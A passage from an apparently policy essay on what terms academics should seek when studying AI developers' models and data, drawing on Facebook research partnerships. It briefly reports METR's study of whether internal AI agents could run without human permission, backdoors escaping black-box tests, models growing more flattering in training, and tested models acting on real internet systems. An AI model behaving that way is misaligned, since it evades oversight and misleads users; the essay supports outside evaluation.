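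This gives evaluators bargaining power, as Arena's new rule on identical models shows, but mainly over tests that developers expect to do well on. Kirgis and colleagues complain that huge investment has gone into measuring what models can do, and nothing comparable into measuring the effects of long personal conversations. A company that would gladly fund a harder mathematics test may hesitate to fund a study of whether its chatbot worsens delusions. Academics whose findings could make a developer look bad have less bargaining power, and their position is closer to that of the researchers who waited for Facebook's data.

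### Which lessons transfer?

| Lesson from social media | Does it apply to AI developers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record exactly what the study tested and when it changed | Whole | A product name, and even an API name, can cover several versions |
| Look for results and versions the company did not show | Whole | Private testing lets a developer publish its best score |
| Disclose funding, ownership and access to data at the start | Whole | FrontierMath's contributors and readers learned too late |
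| Expect access to end | In part | Developers retire models quickly, but can't take back weights that people have downloaded |
| Expect to need the company's consent | In part | True of chat logs, checkpoints and unreleased models, but not of most tests on public ones |
| Treat users' privacy as the main obstacle | In part | It matters more for chat logs than for posts, and much less for weights |
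| Rely on the company to run experiments | Not at all for released models | Researchers can vary the inputs themselves |
| Accept years of delay for the sake of a larger study | Not at all for studies of a current product | The developer will probably have retired the model |

The precedent is strongest for research on how people use chatbots and how developers train their models, because that research depends most on the developers' consent.

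## What terms should an academic study seek from an AI developer?

An academic who needs chat logs, training checkpoints or an unreleased model has to reach an agreement with the developer. The record so far suggests nine terms worth asking for:

| Term | Failure it answers | Where tried | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery date with a stated consequence | Facebook's link data took twenty months | The funders' ultimatum of 2019; EU law | Partly: Facebook met the ultimatum with incomplete data; the EU route has yet to deliver non-public data |
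| Publication without approval, after a short review for privacy and security | A company can block unwelcome results | Social Science One; the 2020 election study | Yes, as far as outsiders know |
| A fixed version, or a dated log of changes | Facebook changed its feed during the experiments | Anthropic's fixed model IDs | Partly: the software around the model can change |
| A written list of the data that exists | Academics had to guess what to request from Meta | Catalogues under EU law | Poorly: many list little that is new |
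| Academic control of the order of papers | Meta's advice put the likely null results first | Not in the 2020 study, where the partners decided jointly | Untested |
| Pooled outside funding | Researchers depend on the company they study | Social Science One | Yes, until the funders left |
| Continued access for replication | OpenAI withdrew Codex; Meta closed CrowdTangle | Archive promised for the 2020 study; Claude Opus 3 | Partly: the company decides |
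| No company summary before publication | Clegg claimed more than the papers supported | The 2020 study | Yes on timing, but academics had no say over the content |
| An observer free to report | Outsiders can't see how partners settle disputes | The 2020 study | Yes, though he could not watch Meta's internal discussions |

Readers should be able to see the agreement as well. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with organisations that test its models before release. One excerpted clause makes the contract's terms confidential. An academic offered that contract should ask for an exception to the clause, or she may be unable to tell readers what she agreed to.

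### Dates, versions and a list of data

Facebook promised its link data before it had built a system that could deliver them. A university could guard against this by asking for a small sample first and hiring researchers only once the sample proves usable. After that, the developer should pay for missed delivery dates. For example, if a waiting team's salaries come to $30,000 a month, the developer could owe the project's common fund $90,000 for a three-month delay. That is a small sum for a large company, but it would keep the researchers employed.

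*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Academics could likewise agree in advance that their own paper will list everything the developer promised but failed to deliver, and will treat any company claim that depends on the missing material as unsupported.

Researchers also need to know which model they are testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless, and have switched to weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded. A log of changes should therefore cover the model, its standing instructions, its safety filters and the software around it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a partial precedent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's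 *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign must keep their model documentation current and preserve it for at least ten years. They must make it available to regulators and to companies that build on the model, but not to academics.

A team can check the log by sending the model the same 200 questions every morning. If the answers shift sharply on a day with no entry, the team can ask the developer what happened.

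The list of data should cover more than datasets. Charnock and colleagues sort the information an evaluator might need into training data, the deployed product's settings, the company's own test results, and its safety measures. For each category, a developer could state in writing what it holds on the research question. It could also sign a statement that it knows of no other records likely to change the answer, so that researchers would not depend, as they did at Meta, on asking exactly the right question.

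### Who can stop a paper?

Outside testers of AI models have only sometimes had the freedom to publish that academics had at Facebook. Under OpenAI's excerpts, a tester must get written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking for confidential material is reasonable, but partners can disagree about what is accurate, and the company can win that disagreement by withholding approval.

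The excerpts also treat the outputs of a non-public model as confidential. That may matter little when a study tests a model shortly before launch, but developers seldom release training checkpoints, so results from one could stay confidential long after the study ended. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

METR obtained better terms in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study whether AI agents used inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that none of the four had the right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

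But each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and any of them could have left silently before giving that permission. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also admits that, to protect its relationships with the companies, it challenged relatively few redactions. It says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An academic agreement could let a developer leave but require the study to name every participant publicly at the start.

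METR did not get the better terms for its next report on a single model. In June, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of its post (METR, 2026). Lawyers may need to check a report for secrets, but it is less clear why communications staff should have to approve it.

A review of this kind does not have to distort a report. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted from its earlier report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said the redactions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. Academics could promise readers a similar list after every such review.

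SecureBio, a group that tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, goes further. It lets developers point out confidential business information before publication but does not let them remove unfavourable findings. If it redacts anything, it says whether the cuts affect its conclusions. These rules build on AEF-1, a standard that evaluation groups wrote together. SecureBio's account gives no example of a developer testing the policy.

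An academic contract could combine these practices. The developer would have thirty days to identify personal data, dangerous technical details or trade secrets of a kind named in the contract, and silence would count as consent to publication. If it thought a finding was wrong, it could write a reply, which the researchers would publish with the paper. An arbitrator could settle disputes over what is secret.

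### The order of papers, publicity and the observer

Even if academics control the order of papers, they may publish the quickest ones first, especially when a developer is about to retire the model. A public list of every planned paper, with its question and current status, would help readers judge the early results. The 2020 team registered its plans, but the plans stayed sealed until publication, so readers of the first papers could not see what the later ones would test.

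Developers usually describe a new model's abilities and risks in a system card, and OpenAI includes summaries of outsiders' tests there. If an academic's findings concern a model that is about to launch, barring the company from summarizing them before the academic publishes means in practice that both sides publish on the same day. SecureBio already publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Academics can't expect to control what a company says, but they could ask to see its text two days before publication and prepare a response.

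Wagner's work on the 2020 study shows that an observer can criticise a partnership and still have access to it. In future studies, the funders should appoint the observer without the developer's involvement, and the observer should start work before the partners negotiate their terms. The observer should also be able to attend the developer's internal meetings about the study and publish interim reports. An observer with that access could have told readers, on the day the first papers appeared, that Facebook's feed had changed during the experiments.

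### Money, and access after publication

AI evaluators fund their work in different ways. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on favourable findings.

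Social Science One avoided that problem because foundations funded it, but few academics could count on similar support. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, very roughly, that even a limited audit lasting from several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund. The money would still come from industry, but a team would not depend on a single company for all of it. King and Persily allow for a similar arrangement, in which a company pays an independent trust that passes the money to researchers.

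Researchers should still have access for replication after the grant ends. King and Persily planned to publish each study's code and keep the data where other academics could use them under controlled conditions. A numerical fingerprint would identify the exact dataset even if its file format changed. An AI developer could publish a similar fingerprint of the checkpoint's weights, keep the checkpoint for three years after publication, and let a second team repeat the tests on the developer's servers. Running an old model for a few weeks would cost far less than offering it to the public for all three years.

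### How much access to request

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described an option between publishing a model and keeping it private, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through a controlled interface. Shevlane's main aim was to prevent misuse while preserving safe uses. Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager applied the idea to outside research in 2023. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites them in arguing that current APIs lack the depth and flexibility that much research needs. Without releasing the weights, a developer could, for example, give researchers an interface that shows the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or lets them train a copy further.

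Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should be able to look inside the model. Charnock and colleagues, who draw on that work, explain that there are too many possible inputs for any set of questions to cover. Questioning a model has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

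*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. Such access provides direct evidence of how a particular system behaves, works whatever the system's design, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, because the minimum may still be too little for many questions.

Charnock and colleagues set out three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators question the model and receive basic information about it. This level includes questioning a training checkpoint, because the evaluator sees only the checkpoint's answers. The middle level adds word probabilities, a partial view of the model's internal activity, and the ability to train the model further on the evaluators' own data. At the highest level, evaluators can fully inspect and alter the model's internal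 activity.

An academic who asks only for the access her question requires gives the developer fewer grounds to refuse. To find out whether a model became more flattering during training, she could put the same questions to four checkpoints without seeing their weights. Apollo Research needed more access for its study of o3 because the method required training copies of each checkpoint.

Auditors want wider access than most academics need, including staff interviews and records of how a company makes decisions. Under the proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the full report would often go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and everyone else would get a summary. A summary could reassure a customer, but other scholars can't check a finding from a summary alone.

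Officials may get deeper access before academics do. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft EU rules under which official evaluations could include a model's weights, the systems that run it, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The rules would not give academics these powers, but a developer that had built a secure way for officials to examine its models could hardly claim that it was impossible to build one for a university.

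### Could two groups keep a trade secret?

King and Persily divided academics into two groups, insiders who see everything and outsiders who publish freely, partly to protect trade secrets. Social Science One hardly tested that protection, because most of its problems came from privacy law and from Facebook's systems not being ready.

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a change in training made a chatbot more willing to agree with false statements. The developer tells senior scholars who have signed confidentiality agreements when it changed its training method. The scholars choose one checkpoint from before the change and one from after, and confirm that nothing else important changed between them. The university team tests the two checkpoints, labeled A and B, and publishes the difference without learning the method.

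This would protect the secret and still produce a result, but the team could report only that B agreed with false statements more often than A. If the method was the secret, other developers could not learn from the paper what to avoid. Readers would also have to take the senior scholars' word that the two checkpoints were comparable.

Companies use a similar arrangement in mergers, where a "clean team" sees a rival's confidential information but takes no part in decisions that could exploit it. Suitable people may be harder to find in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts own shares in the leading developers, and recommends that nobody lead an audit of a company in which they directly hold shares. Scholars who advise on several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

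In METR's pilot, the same staff saw non-public information and wrote the public report, which suggests that two groups are not always necessary. One group may be simpler than appointing a commission when a study needs only a few confidential facts. Two groups make more sense when researchers must choose between many checkpoints or datasets whose descriptions are secret.

A new commission should also avoid having to police the company it is bargaining with, as Social Science One's co-chairs had to do. The independent observer could do the policing instead.

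### Checking a developer's data with planted records

Researchers could test a developer's data for gaps, such as the American users missing from Facebook's link data. They would create accounts, record everything they do with them, and check whether that activity appears in the data the developer delivers.

Suppose the developer silently drops half of all accounts at random. Each planted account has a 50% chance of surviving. The chance that ten planted accounts all survive, so that the researcher notices nothing, is:

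0.5^10 ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%

Smaller gaps are harder to find. If the developer drops 5% of accounts, ten planted accounts all survive about 60% of the time. The researcher needs about sixty to bring that chance below 5%:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6%

To detect a loss of 1% with the same confidence, she would need about 300.

These calculations assume that every account is equally likely to be missing from the data, but Facebook's error removed only users with no detectable political leaning. If a researcher had planted a thousand accounts that followed political pages, all of them would have remained in the data, while a single account that showed no political leaning could have exposed the error.

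Nobody knows in advance which type of user will be missing from the data, so the planted accounts must cover every type. For a chatbot, the types could include free and paying customers, phone and browser users, people who talk instead of type, people who rarely log in, and speakers of each main language. Sixty accounts of one type would give a researcher about a 95% chance of detecting that 5% of that type is missing, so covering twelve types would take 720 accounts.

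The contract would have to permit the planted accounts and, like a safe harbour, promise not to punish the people who run them. It should also state which users the developer may leave out of the data, such as suspected bots, because otherwise the developer could have a legitimate reason to remove the planted accounts. The observer could keep the list of accounts sealed until the data arrive, so that the staff preparing the data can't give those accounts special treatment.

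Differential privacy complicates the check, because the noise would hide a single planted account. The researcher could look for her accounts before the company adds noise, or plant a group large enough to stand out. Facebook's noise for likes had a standard deviation of 22. If 200 planted accounts in the same demographic group had liked one otherwise unused link in the same month, the published count would have fallen within about 43 of 200 in 95% of cases. If half the accounts were missing, it would have been near 100. (Enough of the accounts would also have had to share the link publicly to clear Facebook's cut-off.)

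Simpler checks can catch large errors. If a developer had to supply the number of users behind its counts, academics could compare that number with the figures the company gives regulators or investors. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) also recommends letting researchers collect public platform data independently, partly to validate what the company provides. For private chat logs, volunteers could donate their histories, and researchers could check whether those chats appear in the developer's records. None of these methods shows whether the developer's categories make sense or whether it has labeled accounts correctly.

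### Leaks, liability and cost

Developers have reason to worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues explain that outsiders can use a model's word probabilities to work out its size and parts of its design. As safeguards, they suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and work on the company's premises. Evaluators already take their own precautions. At METR, only researchers assigned to an evaluation can see a non-public model's answers, and colleagues refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Models being tested can also act on real systems on the internet. After this happened in two partners' security tests, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its approach to outside testing.

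Legal liability is harder to share. A university can sign the contract and accept responsibility for its own staff's mistakes, but it could not cover a penalty like the $5 billion Facebook agreed to pay. The partners could reduce the risk by asking the regulator for a written opinion before the study starts. For some ChatGPT data, academics could instead use the EU's access process for vetted researchers, under which OpenAI has a legal duty to share the data.

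Outside access also takes staff time. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reports that Anthropic said working with METR required "significant science and engineering support". A commenter there said Anthropic had been rebuilding its systems while trying to keep the model available to METR, and that both organisations kept changing their contacts. Charnock and colleagues suggest a permanent liaison and standard contract terms, which would help with the changing contacts but wouldn't reduce the engineering work.

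The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". No law obliges developers to grant academics most kinds of deeper access, so developers can decide when an assessment is appropriate. King and Persily warned that academics who insist on unrestricted rights will get no data. METR offered companies the option of withdrawing quietly because it depends on good relations with them, and it got access to the most capable models they were using internally. An evaluator with stricter terms might have got no access.

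Academics should therefore decide beforehand which terms they can give up. A log of changes, a list of data, a count of users and a public contract place relatively little burden on an honest developer, so refusing to provide them should make academics suspicious. Penalties for late delivery and three years of replication access are a greater burden, and a team might accept weaker versions of both in exchange for data that nobody outside the company has seen.

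A research team should not give up the right to publish, because readers can't tell how many unfavourable results a developer with a veto has blocked. If the developer won't grant that right, the team would do better to study a public model or donated chats, even if it has to ask a narrower question.
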